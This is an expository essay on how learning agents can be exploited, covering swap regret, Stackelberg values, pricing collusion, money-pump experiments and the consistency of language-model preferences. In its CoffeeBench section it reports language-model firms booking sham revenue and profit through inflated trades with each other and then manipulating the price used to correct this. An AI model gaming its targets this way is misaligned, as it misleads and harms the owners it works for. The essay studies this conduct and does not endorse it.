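In one example, the item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 0.50 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. A seller who charges a fixed price can earn at most 0.25 per round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. This seller instead gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and charges 1 for the last 600. For each value, the buyer keeps a separate record of what buying would have earned if the item had been worth that much in every round.

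| Value of the item | Total for buying after 600 free rounds | Change per round at a price of 1 | When the buyer stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 150 | −0.75 | After round 800 |
| 0.50 | 300 | −0.50 | Not before the end |
| 1 | 600 | 0 | Never |

The seller makes a sale in every round from 601 to 800, and in about half of the last 400 rounds, for a total of 400. With more options and careful timing, the seller can collect nearly all of the 600 that the items are worth to the buyer. The same scheme works even if the seller doesn't know how often each value comes up.

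When the item is worth 0.50, the buyer's total for buying ends at zero, the same as never buying, so the buyer has no regret. But it would have ended with 200 if it had copied what it did at a value of 0.25 and stopped after round 800. Braverman and colleagues designed a learner that also avoids this kind of regret. Against that learner, the seller can't do noticeably better than the best fixed price.

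A simpler precaution is never to bid more than the item is worth. This helps only partly, because in the same example the seller can still earn 350 by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it later. The weakness may matter in practice, because Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that advertisers' bids on Bing largely fit no-regret learning.

### Beating a learner with one change of plan

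A strategic partner can exploit a learner even without private information. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares what a partner can earn against a learner with what it could earn against a rational player. The benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most a partner can earn per round if it publicly commits to a strategy and the other side then plays a best response.

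The table is their example with one small payoff set to 0.1. Each cell lists the partner's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The partner would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, a rational opponent chooses Middle and the partner gets −2. If it commits to Bottom less often, it averages at most 0 whether the opponent plays Left or Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

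Now suppose the partner faces a learner that plays whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. Regret matching, the rule that CFR uses, would make the same choices in all but a few rounds. The partner plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| Rounds | Partner | Learner | Learner's totals for Left, Middle and Right at the end | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
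| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | about 900 |

Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but the learner doesn't play it before the game ends because it did badly in the first half. The learner earns 50 in the first 500 rounds, loses it in the next 50 and earns nothing after that. No single action would have earned more than zero, so the learner has no regret. The partner has made about 0.9 per round, though it could not have made anything from a rational player.

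The learner ended with zero, so the partner's 900 did not come from the learner. It would also have ended with zero against a partner who committed to half Top and half Bottom. But it missed the chance to earn 450 by playing Middle in the last 450 rounds.

### Swap regret

Ordinary regret, also called external regret, compares a player's results with a single action played throughout. *Swap regret* allows a different replacement for each action that the player used:

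swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [uₜ(π(bₜ)) − uₜ(bₜ)]

Here bₜ is the action the learner played in round t, uₜ(b) is what action b would have earned in that round, and π is a rule that replaces each action with another or leaves it alone. In the example, the best rule replaces Right with Middle and leaves Left alone. This gains 1 in each of the last 450 rounds, so the learner's swap regret is 450 although its ordinary regret is zero.

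Deng and colleagues proved that a partner can't average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner whose swap regret per round goes to zero:

1. Take all the rounds in which the learner played one particular action, such as Right. The partner's moves in those rounds form some mixture of Top and Bottom.
2. If the learner played Right often and has low swap regret, Right must be close to a best response to that mixture.
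3. The partner could therefore have earned about the same per round by publicly committing to the mixture.
4. No commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value, so the partner's average in those rounds can't be much higher. The same is true for every other action.

Such a learner would escape the trap above. Hartline explains that the learner keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it plays each action. When it moves to Right, the record for Right contains only rounds in which the partner played Bottom, so Middle soon looks better. One way to build this learner is to run a copy of an ordinary no-regret method for each action and combine the copies' recommendations.

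A learner with only two actions doesn't need an extra method to keep its swap regret low. The only new replacement rule is to exchange the two actions, and the regret for that is the sum of the regrets for always playing one and always playing the other, so it is small if both of those are small. Some games are also safe for learners that do have swap regret. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) cites a proof that nobody can manipulate learners based on gradient ascent in repeated first-price auctions.

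Low swap regret doesn't guarantee a good deal. Suppose a seller who would accept 8,000 for a car keeps asking 9,900 from a buyer who would pay up to 10,000. Buying at 9,900 is the buyer's best response, so any no-regret buyer will learn to do it. The seller then gets 1,900 of the 2,000 in value each trade creates. Deng and colleagues proved more generally that a partner can earn close to the Stackelberg value from any no-regret learner, provided none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated.

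### How much is left to win, and how hard it is to find

In two-player zero-sum games, a learner's ordinary regret limits an exploiter's total gain but doesn't reduce it to zero. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives the example of a goalkeeper who leans toward the side that would have been best to cover so far. A kicker who knows this rule can score extra goals by influencing which way the goalkeeper leans. With a standard learning rate, her extra goals can grow with the square root of the number of kicks, so a hundred times as many kicks bring only ten times as many extra goals. Random errors in the goalkeeper's records don't generally remove this advantage.

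In general-sum games, the extra gain can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, but finding the best plan is harder than in zero-sum games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get close to the best possible result against a mean-based learner, and in some games every efficient algorithm falls short by a fixed amount per round. In zero-sum games, an exploiter can come within the learner's regret of the best possible total just by playing a best response to the learner's current probabilities in each round.

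This difficulty gives a learner little protection, because an exploiter doesn't need the best plan. In the example from Deng and colleagues, switching once from Top to Bottom was enough.

### Several moves and private information

Swap regret is harder to define when a player makes several decisions or has private information. Suppose a bidder bids high half the time, whether the item is good or bad. It could be alternating between bidding high on everything and bidding low on everything, or between bidding high only on good items and bidding high only on bad ones. A rule that replaces one plan with another may give different results in the two cases, so the bidder's swap regret depends on which plans we use to describe its behaviour.

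Researchers have proposed several definitions of swap regret. The strongest protect the learner but may be too hard to minimize, while others are easy to minimize but have unclear guarantees. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) introduced *profile swap regret*, which avoids this trade-off. It splits the average record of both players' moves into parts in which each player uses a fixed strategy, then adds up what the learner could have gained by playing a best response in each part. The profile swap regret is the smallest total that any such split gives.

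In two-player games with several moves or private information, a learner holds every partner to the Stackelberg value in the long run if and only if it keeps its profile swap regret low. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also give an efficient learning method that keeps the partner's total extra gain from growing faster than the square root of the number of rounds. However, calculating a learner's profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, so an outsider may be unable to check that it is low.

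### When both sides are learning to set prices

Two sellers with low regret can also do well together at their customers' expense. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing, to a customer who will pay up to 10. The customer buys from the cheaper shop, and the shops split the sale if their prices match. Competition should push the price almost to zero. But suppose the shops' prices always match and vary like this:

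| Price at both shops | Share of rounds | Each shop earns in these rounds | Average per round if one shop had always charged 0.01 less than this price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 50% | 1.25 | 2.49 |
| 5.00 | 25% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10.00 | 25% | 5.00 | 2.50 |

Each shop earns 2.50 per round on average. No fixed price would have earned more, because a low price brings in little per sale and a high one wins few sales, so neither shop has any ordinary regret even though the average price is 5. But both have a lot of swap regret, because whenever a shop charged 10, it could have charged 9.99 and taken the whole sale. Slightly undercutting each of the other two prices would also have won the whole sale.

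Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, proved that two sellers with equal costs can sustain high prices in this way for any demand in which customers don't buy more at higher prices. In their calculations, the best such arrangement gave each seller about 37% of a monopolist's profit. If both sellers have low swap regret, prices fall close to cost. One seller with low swap regret may not be enough to bring prices down, but two are enough in a market of three or more. If no seller has low swap regret, profits still shrink quickly as sellers join, and they became negligible with more than five.

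Maiti and colleagues stress that no-regret sellers can end up charging high prices but won't necessarily do so. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports simulations in which two standard no-regret methods reliably reached competitive prices. Gibson's theorem is a reason to expect the same of regret matching. A strategy that nearly always charges 9.99 and occasionally 0.01 dominates charging 10. Once 10 is eliminated, a similar strategy dominates charging 9.99, and so on down to one or two cents.

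*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) summarizes earlier results in which mean-based sellers also reach competitive prices when they face each other. However, a strategic partner can manipulate these methods. In pricing, a seller can push prices above the equilibrium level by using a simple fixed strategy against a no-regret rival.

Hartline suggests that regulators could test for competitive pricing by estimating swap regret from sales data, without seeing a seller's code. The test can miss high prices when the regulator doesn't know the seller's costs, because those prices may look competitive for a seller with higher costs.

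### Which regret protects against which exploiter

| Exploiter | What the learner needs to keep low | What the exploiter can still earn |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent in a two-player zero-sum game | Ordinary regret | The game value, plus an advantage per round that shrinks toward zero |
| Partner in a game with one choice each per round | Swap regret | The Stackelberg value |
| Partner in a game with several moves or private information | Profile swap regret | The Stackelberg value |
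| Two opponents working together | Low regret isn't enough | As much as they would win from the learner's best fixed strategy |

All of these measures require a consistent number for how good each result is for the learner, so nobody can calculate them for the academic whose preferences among three posts are circular.

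## Do trading and negotiating partners remove inconsistent preferences?

People who lose money to a money pump in the laboratory soon give more consistent answers, and they can also become more consistent in choices that nobody exploits. They mostly become consistent by lowering some of their stated prices, so their preferences may not have changed. Language models also contradict themselves about what things are worth, but trading with other models doesn't reliably correct them. A trading partner may not notice a mistake or may gain by going along with it, and even a model that loses money may not learn from the loss.

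### Choosing one bet but pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between two bets and later put a price on each bet separately. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, a review of the research that followed, gives one of the pairs:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
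|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 35 in 36 to win $4 | 1 in 36 to lose $1 | +$3.86 |
| Riskier bet | 11 in 36 to win $16 | 25 in 36 to lose $1.50 | +$3.85 |

Many people choose a safer bet over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one. For example, someone might be willing to sell the safer bet for $3 but ask $5 for the riskier one. Judging by the prices, this person values the riskier bet more, which contradicts their choice. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*.

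When people in the 1971 study played or sold the bets for real, 32% of their responses had this pattern and only 5% had the opposite one. Careless mistakes alone would probably produce a more even split. Lichtenstein and Slovic later got similar results from gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment in 1979 to discredit the finding, but they reproduced it.

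In Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation, people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down too little. The $16 prize therefore inflates the price of the riskier bet, while the $4 prize has little effect on the price of the safer one. Choosing between the bets doesn't require an answer in dollars, so the size of the prize has less influence.

Most of these experiments gave people a reason to state their true price. The experimenter drew a random offer. If it was at least as high as the person's stated price, they sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise they played the bet. Someone who would accept $3 but asked for $5 therefore risked missing an offer of $4.

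The expected cost of a contradiction was still tiny. The economist Glenn Harrison estimated it at about 0.6 cents per decision in two of the experiments. It was this low partly because experimenters carried out only one of each person's 18 decisions. Braga argues that the true cost may have been substantially higher. Either way, someone running a money pump can take the whole gap between the two prices, which is $2 in the example.

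### Trading against inconsistent people

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien ran such a money pump in 1985. Each person chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve. They knew that the experimenter could make any trade that fitted their answers, but not what the experimenter planned to do. After all 18 decisions, the experimenter traded once on each reversal. With the prices above, the trades would be:

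1. The experimenter sells the person the riskier bet for $5.
2. The person swaps it for the safer bet, which they had said they preferred.
3. The experimenter buys back the safer bet for $3.

The person again has no bet, but has lost $2 of the $7 they started with. Everyone then repeated the full set of decisions. A comparison group did the same without the money pump.

| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
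|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Money pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Reversals fell by about a third in the group that lost money to the money pump and by 11% in the comparison group. But the first group started with more reversals, and both groups ended with almost the same number. The difference is clearer in the amount a trader could take from each person, estimated by multiplying the number of reversals by the average gap. Between the first and second runs, that amount fell from roughly $7.90 to $2.80 in the group that lost money and from about $9.10 to $5.70 in the comparison group, so some of the improvement came from practice alone.

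In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu taught the lesson much more directly. They presented one pair of bets at a time, traded immediately on any reversal, and repeated the same pair until the person's answers were consistent. The 29 people who reversed on the first pair stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds of losses.

| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who reversed at first, out of 83 | 29 (35%) | 16 (19%) | 7 (8%) |

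People who lost money seem to have applied the lesson to new bets, although the second pair alone is weak evidence. On that pair, 17% of those who had already lost money reversed again (5 of 29), compared with 20% of those who had not. On the third pair, only one of the 40 people who had ever lost money reversed, compared with six of the 43 who had never lost any. Those 43 had been consistent on both earlier pairs, so their higher rate suggests that the others had learned from their losses.

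Chu and Chu's subjects learned faster than Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's, perhaps because they lost money within moments of contradicting themselves instead of having to finish 18 decisions first. But Chu and Chu never let anyone play the bets. Braga points out that subjects could therefore avoid losing money by giving any consistent set of answers, whatever they thought of the bets.

### Did preferences change, or only prices?

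Someone who chooses the safer of two bets but prices it at $3 and the riskier one at $5 can stop the money pump by lowering the price of the riskier bet, raising the price of the safer one, or choosing the riskier bet instead. The trader makes nothing in any of these cases, so the money pump puts pressure on people to be consistent but doesn't show which answer was wrong.

People who stop reversing their preferences mostly do so by lowering the price they put on the riskier bet. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether people who had learned to be consistent under market-like pressure would also be consistent without it. They were, even in hypothetical choices about environmental outcomes, such as seeing a grizzly bear. They stopped reversing by lowering their stated values rather than changing which bet they chose.

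*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes a 2007 follow-up by Cherry and Shogren. People who saw only hypothetical money pumps, and lost nothing themselves, learned the same lesson. Both real and hypothetical money pumps also tended to lower the prices people later put on unlikely prizes outside the paired questions. A trader can't run a money pump on a single price, so these people had changed how they priced unlikely prizes in general, not just learned to avoid a particular trap.

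An earlier experiment suggests the prices were the main problem. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman also offered people a fixed sum that often fell between their two prices, such as $4 for someone who had named $3 and $5. In almost two-thirds of these cases, the person preferred the fixed sum to either bet, even though they had priced the riskier bet above it. In only 10% of them were the three choices circular, with the safer bet preferred to the riskier one, the riskier one to the money, and the money to the safer bet.

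The laboratory money pumps therefore mostly corrected prices that didn't match people's choices. They are weaker evidence about circular preferences, like those of the academic and the dean. In a series of experiments where people made choices but never stated prices, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found circular preferences in the predicted direction in 14% of cases and in the opposite direction in 3%. They expected these circles because people may anticipate regretting a choice, and that regret depends on which option they turned down.

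The number of reversals also depends on how researchers ask people to value a bet. They can ask for a sum of money, or for the chance of winning a fixed prize that would be as good as the bet. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, found fewer reversals with the second kind of question. Reversals may therefore fall because people find a question easier to answer consistently, even if their preferences haven't changed.

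### Markets without a money pump

Loomes and colleagues argue that most people meet an obvious money pump only in confidence tricks. People probably avoid these tricks by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than by having consistent preferences. Professional arbitrageurs affect market prices, but ordinary customers rarely trade with them directly. The experimenters therefore tested whether repeated trading would reduce preference reversals when nobody exploited them.

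In the experiment, 175 students bought and sold two bets in auctions. One bet had a 19% chance of paying £18 and the other an 81% chance of paying £4. Each auction ran six times, and after each round the students learned the price and whether they had traded. At the end, they chose between the two bets.

| Prices from | Safer bet chosen, riskier priced higher | Riskier bet chosen, safer priced higher |
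|---|---|---|
| First selling auction | 49 | 10 |
| Sixth selling auction | 42 | 19 |
| First buying auction | 39 | 10 |
| Sixth buying auction | 41 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose slightly in both kinds of auction. Experience reduced another inconsistency, the gap between what students would pay for a bet and what they would accept to sell it. So the auctions somewhat changed how students set prices, but did little to make those prices agree with their choices.

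An auction gives bidders a reason to correct only the mistakes that cost them money. Suppose a student thinks a bet is worth £3 but bids £5. If the price is £2, she buys it for less than she thinks it is worth, and if the price is £6, she doesn't buy it. She regrets her bid only if the price is between £3 and £5. A poker agent's mistakes likewise go uncorrected in situations that a best-responding opponent avoids, because they never affect the outcome.

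James Cox and David Grether got a more encouraging result in 1996 from auctions where the lowest bidder sold a bet at the second-lowest price. Among people who chose the safer bet, the share who priced the riskier one higher fell from 75% in the first auction to 28% in the fifth. But among people who chose the riskier bet, the share who priced the safer one higher rose from 8% to 33%. Loomes and colleagues suggest that sellers moved their prices toward the previous market price, which in this kind of auction was close to the bottom of the range. That would lower the prices of riskier bets most, because people disagree more about them. Copying a price can therefore reduce reversals without reflecting what the bet is worth to the seller. The later experiment used the median price to limit this effect.

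Other studies suggest that people can become consistent without anyone exploiting them. In 1994, Peter Bohm asked finance students to choose between 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months and 1,200 in fifteen months, and to bid for both. When the payments were hypothetical, most people who chose the earlier payment bid more for the later one. With real money, only 15% did, and a similar share of those who chose the later payment bid more for the earlier one. *The Market* (List and Millimet, 2004) also reports considerable evidence that markets can make people more rational.

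Repeated trading therefore sometimes helps correct inconsistent preferences, but it did so most reliably when the trader noticed each inconsistency and profited from it, and the person who lost the money could learn from the loss. When language models trade, at least one of these conditions is often missing.

### Do language models price things consistently?

Some systems choose an option for a person by asking a language model what that person would pay for various options. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers are consistent with one another. They gave six models short descriptions of people's preferences and asked two kinds of questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

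Suppose a model estimates that a person would pay up to $400 for flight A, which costs $360, and up to $500 for flight B, which costs $380. Flight A is then worth $40 more than its price, and flight B is worth $120 more. If the researchers ask the model how much B's price would have to change to make the two offers equally good, its answer should be an $80 increase.

Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, which let them separate lasting contradictions from random variation. They then looked for the set of values that best fitted all the answers, allowing each flight, apartment and room to have any dollar value. The table shows the average remaining misfit as a percentage of the listed prices, and how often the two kinds of question conflicted in 48 comparisons.

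| Model | Misfit for flights | Misfit for hotels | Comparisons with a clear conflict | Comparisons where the preferred offer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

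No model's answers fitted a single set of values. Most conflicts changed only the size of a preference, but in up to an eighth of the comparisons, a model's separate prices favoured one offer and its direct comparison favoured the other. This resembles the human preference reversal, but the rates aren't comparable because Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their bets to produce reversals, and Ford and colleagues tested no people.

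The test also assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person, so it would count some reasonable answers from someone on a tight budget as inconsistent. Each question was a separate conversation, so the model couldn't check its earlier answers. The models were not the newest of 2026, and later ones may be more consistent.

A trader could exploit a model that acted on both kinds of answer. Suppose the model prices the flights at $400 and $500 as above, but in a direct comparison it rates flight A $30 higher than flight B. A customer who holds a ticket for flight B lets the model trade for them:

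1. The model swaps flight B for flight A and pays $30.
2. It sells flight A back for $400.
3. It buys flight B for $500.

The customer ends up with the original ticket and $130 less. But no one traded on the models' answers in the study, so no one lost money because of their contradictions. Most systems that use such answers also rely on only one kind of question, so the people running them may never find out that another kind would have given a different result.

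### When both partners gain from a bad trade

Even a partner that notices a flaw in an agent's goals may have no reason to exploit it. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade in which language models run two farms, two roasting companies and two retailers. The models negotiate by message, buy and sell, and handle invoices and stock. In the main experiment, each model tries to maximize its own firm's earnings over 90 simulated days, and *CoffeeBench* compares eight models by putting each in charge of one of the roasting companies.

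When the goal was profit, none of the eight models traded with the rival roaster. The researchers then ran 30-day simulations in which both roasters had to reach $20,000 in revenue or lose their jobs. The instructions said that profits and costs were irrelevant to the evaluation. Neither roaster knew that the other had the same target.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ran the first roaster, proposed that the two firms sell each other the same kind of coffee at an inflated price. In one run, each sold the other 30 kg at $1,000 per kg, about 60 times the market price. Each firm booked $30,000 in revenue, although neither gained anything from the exchange. Whether the trade happened depended on which model ran the second roaster.

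| Model running the second roaster | Runs with an inflated trade, revenue target | Runs with an inflated trade, profit target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but declined, replying that the revenue would have "no real economic substance". The other models mostly accepted. With only three runs for each pair, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between always accepting and never accepting is unlikely to be due to chance.

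A partner interested in profit could have bought the first roaster's 30 kg at $1,000 per kg and sold the same amount back at $1,100. The roaster would still have booked $30,000 in revenue, but it would have owed $3,000 more than it was due. This would be a money pump against the firm's owners, but not a loss by the roaster's own target, which counted only sales. The model's goal was consistent, though it didn't match what the owners of a real firm would want.

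The partners had no reason to correct this mismatch, because they had the same target and gained from the same trade. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused the trade, but this cost the first roaster only the missed revenue. GPT-6 Astra's weights didn't change during the runs, so it could propose the same trade to its next partner.

The profit target produced a similar trade because a firm records a sale as income immediately but counts the cost of its stock only when it uses or sells it. In one run, two copies of GPT-6 Astra each sold the other 1 kg of unroasted coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times what it had cost. Each booked nearly $12,000 in profit and kept the kilogram it had bought. One of them later turned down real orders from both retailers because roasting would have used up the expensive coffee first.

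When the researchers reduced the value of overpriced stock at the end of each run, only one inflated trade remained across the twelve runs. But the two copies of GPT-6 Astra then found a way to influence the market price used for this correction. They stopped selling high-grade coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the rule accepted. By contrast, adding a sentence to the instructions that either warned of an audit or forbade fraud eliminated the inflated trades. The models then tried to reach their targets by legitimate means, such as selling below cost.

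### Buyers who keep losing

In another simulated market, the sellers did profit from a weakness in the buyers, but the buyers never overcame it. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 play four buyers and four expert sellers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the expert, like a mechanic or doctor, can tell which. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, who has to pay whether or not the treatment works.

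In one version, buyers can see which treatment they received, so the expert has to charge its listed price. Buyers can then predict which treatment the expert will choose by comparing the profit on each.

| Price of cheap treatment | Price of expensive treatment | Expert's profit on each | What a selfish expert does | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 and 1 | Has no reason to cheat | 5 |
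| 3 | 6 | 1 and 0 | Always gives the cheap treatment | 2 |

The second price list looks better but leaves the buyer worse off, because half the time the problem remains unsolved. Erlei and Meub found that the model's buyers focused on low prices and ignored the experts' incentives. Experts not instructed to care about others kept cheating throughout 16 rounds. Letting buyers recognize experts who had cheated them before had only small and inconsistent effects.

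The buyers' mistake was a failure to reason about the seller, not a contradiction in their preferences. Still, they differed sharply from Chu and Chu's subjects, most of whom stopped losing money within two rounds. The model's buyers could see their past results in the prompt, including the rounds in which they had paid for a treatment that didn't work. They learned from this record to enter the market more often, partly because competition had lowered prices. But a failed treatment doesn't show why the expert cheated, whereas in the laboratory money pump, the subjects' contradictory answers led directly to the loss.

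Changing the rules or the experts' goals worked better than experience. When the rules required experts to solve every buyer's problem, all the buyers took part even in a single round. Experts told to care about equality or the total gain almost never left a big problem unsolved. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) likewise found in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* that models generally reached better results under fixed matching rules than by negotiating freely. Free negotiation more often produced unstable matches, in which two participants would both prefer each other to the partners they got.

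### Training against a partner

In the coffee and expert markets, the models' weights stayed fixed, so losses could affect only what a model read in its prompt. Earlier negotiation programs did learn from practice. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained programs to negotiate in English over how to divide books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each side. A program first learned to imitate human negotiations, then practised against a fixed copy of itself to win more points. It learned to bargain harder, and sometimes claimed to value an item that was worthless to it so that it could later concede it. Because the copy was fixed, it could not learn from its losses.

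Training the losing side as well would meet the third condition, but a partner's profit is a poor measure of an agent's inconsistency. In CoffeeBench's main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 offered farmers an average of 15% less than they asked, while the other models offered 2% to 9% less. It paid about $4 per kg for unroasted coffee, while the others paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues describe this advantage as largely a transfer from the farms. The farms could have had consistent preferences and still accepted low prices, because selling cheaply was better than not selling. A partner trained only to maximize profit may therefore learn to bargain hard without looking for contradictions in the other side's preferences.

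Chu and Chu's design avoids this problem because the trades end where they began, so the trader can gain only from inconsistent answers. Developers could train a negotiating model the same way, by penalizing it only for losses in trades that return it to its starting position. Those trades are zero-sum, like poker, even though ordinary bargaining isn't.

As with the Go and Street Fighter agents, researchers could test the finished model by training a new trader to find money pumps that the model hadn't encountered. If the trader succeeded, the model would have learned to avoid particular sequences of trades without becoming consistent in general.

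A model could also pass this test without representing anyone's preferences well. If it valued every flight at $400 and always chose the cheapest, no trader could take money from it through a cycle of trades. But it would book a customer onto a flight with two stops and an overnight wait to save a dollar. Ford and colleagues also distinguish consistency from accuracy, and recommend checking a model's answers against those of the people it represents.

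## Does an arbitrageur make a language model's beliefs coherent beyond the bets it makes?

It sometimes does, though the evidence comes from small models and short lists of bets. In one study, using an arbitrageur's trades to correct a model's forecasts removed most of the contradictions the arbitrageur bet on but made others worse. In another, training a model against a trader made the model more consistent on a pattern that the trader never bet on. In theory, a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit ends up with fully coherent beliefs, but nobody can calculate how long that takes.

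### A reasoner that faces every efficient trader

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) studies how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't had time to check. The usual standard of coherence is too strict for this. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so a coherent agent must be certain of it even if the agent has never calculated the digit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) notes that a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that an agent doesn't can make a Dutch book against the agent.

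Their alternative limits the bookmaker's computing power. Each day, the reasoner posts prices between 0 and 1 for shares in mathematical claims, and a share pays 1 if its claim is true. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven claims. Traders take the bookmaker's role. They are programs whose running time grows at most polynomially with the number of days. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit, where "possible" means consistent with the claims proven so far. A reasoner that no such trader can exploit is a *logical inductor*.

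For example, suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 100. By then the trader has spent 50 on shares worth 100. It exploits the reasoner because it gains another 0.50 every day after that and never risked more than 50.

Several kinds of consistency follow from resisting all efficient traders at once:

- **Prices settle down.** If a price kept swinging between 0.40 and 0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
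- **The final prices are coherent.** If two claims can't both be true, but the price of "one or the other" stayed different from the sum of their prices, a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the other every day.
- **Prices can run ahead of proofs.** Suppose a program quickly generates theorems whose proofs take much longer to find. The reasoner learns to price each new theorem close to 1 when it appears, because otherwise a trader could buy it cheaply and wait for the proof.

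Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. The algorithm lists every efficient trader, gives each a budget and combines their trades, giving less weight to traders later in the list. Each day it finds prices at which the combined trades can gain at most a tiny amount.

Such prices exist only if traders change their orders gradually as prices change. For the claim "the price of this claim is below 0.50", a trader that bought at any price below 0.50 and sold at any other would make money at every price. If it has to move gradually from buying to selling, there is some price in between at which it does neither. A logical inductor's prices for a series of claims like this approach 0.50.

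These guarantees allow any finite amount of exploitation. The reasoner can post contradictory prices for a million days and still meet them, as long as no trader's winnings grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that no program can calculate how long the prices will take to become accurate. For any provable claim, such a program would give a date by which the price comes within any chosen distance of 1. Prices of unprovable claims settle below 1, so checking prices on such dates would reveal whether any given claim is provable, which no program can do in general. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

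A logical inductor becomes coherent in general because its traders cover every pattern an efficient program can find. Experiments with language models have used only a few kinds of bets.

### Measuring forecasts by an arbitrageur's profit

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models for the probabilities of future events and checked whether the answers were consistent with each other. They used ten checks, including whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, and whether the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A equals the probability of both.

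The arbitrageur in their measure trades with a market maker that starts from the model's forecasts. If the arbitrageur moves a price from p to p′, it earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives rain and dry weather 0.60 each. The arbitrageur moves both prices to 0.50 and earns ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.041 whatever the weather. In general, its guaranteed profit from forecasts p for an event and q for its negation is

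profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Under this rule, the arbitrageur profits more from errors near certainty. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 for a statement and its negation give a profit of 0.010, but 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.10. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, failed more than half of the negation checks.

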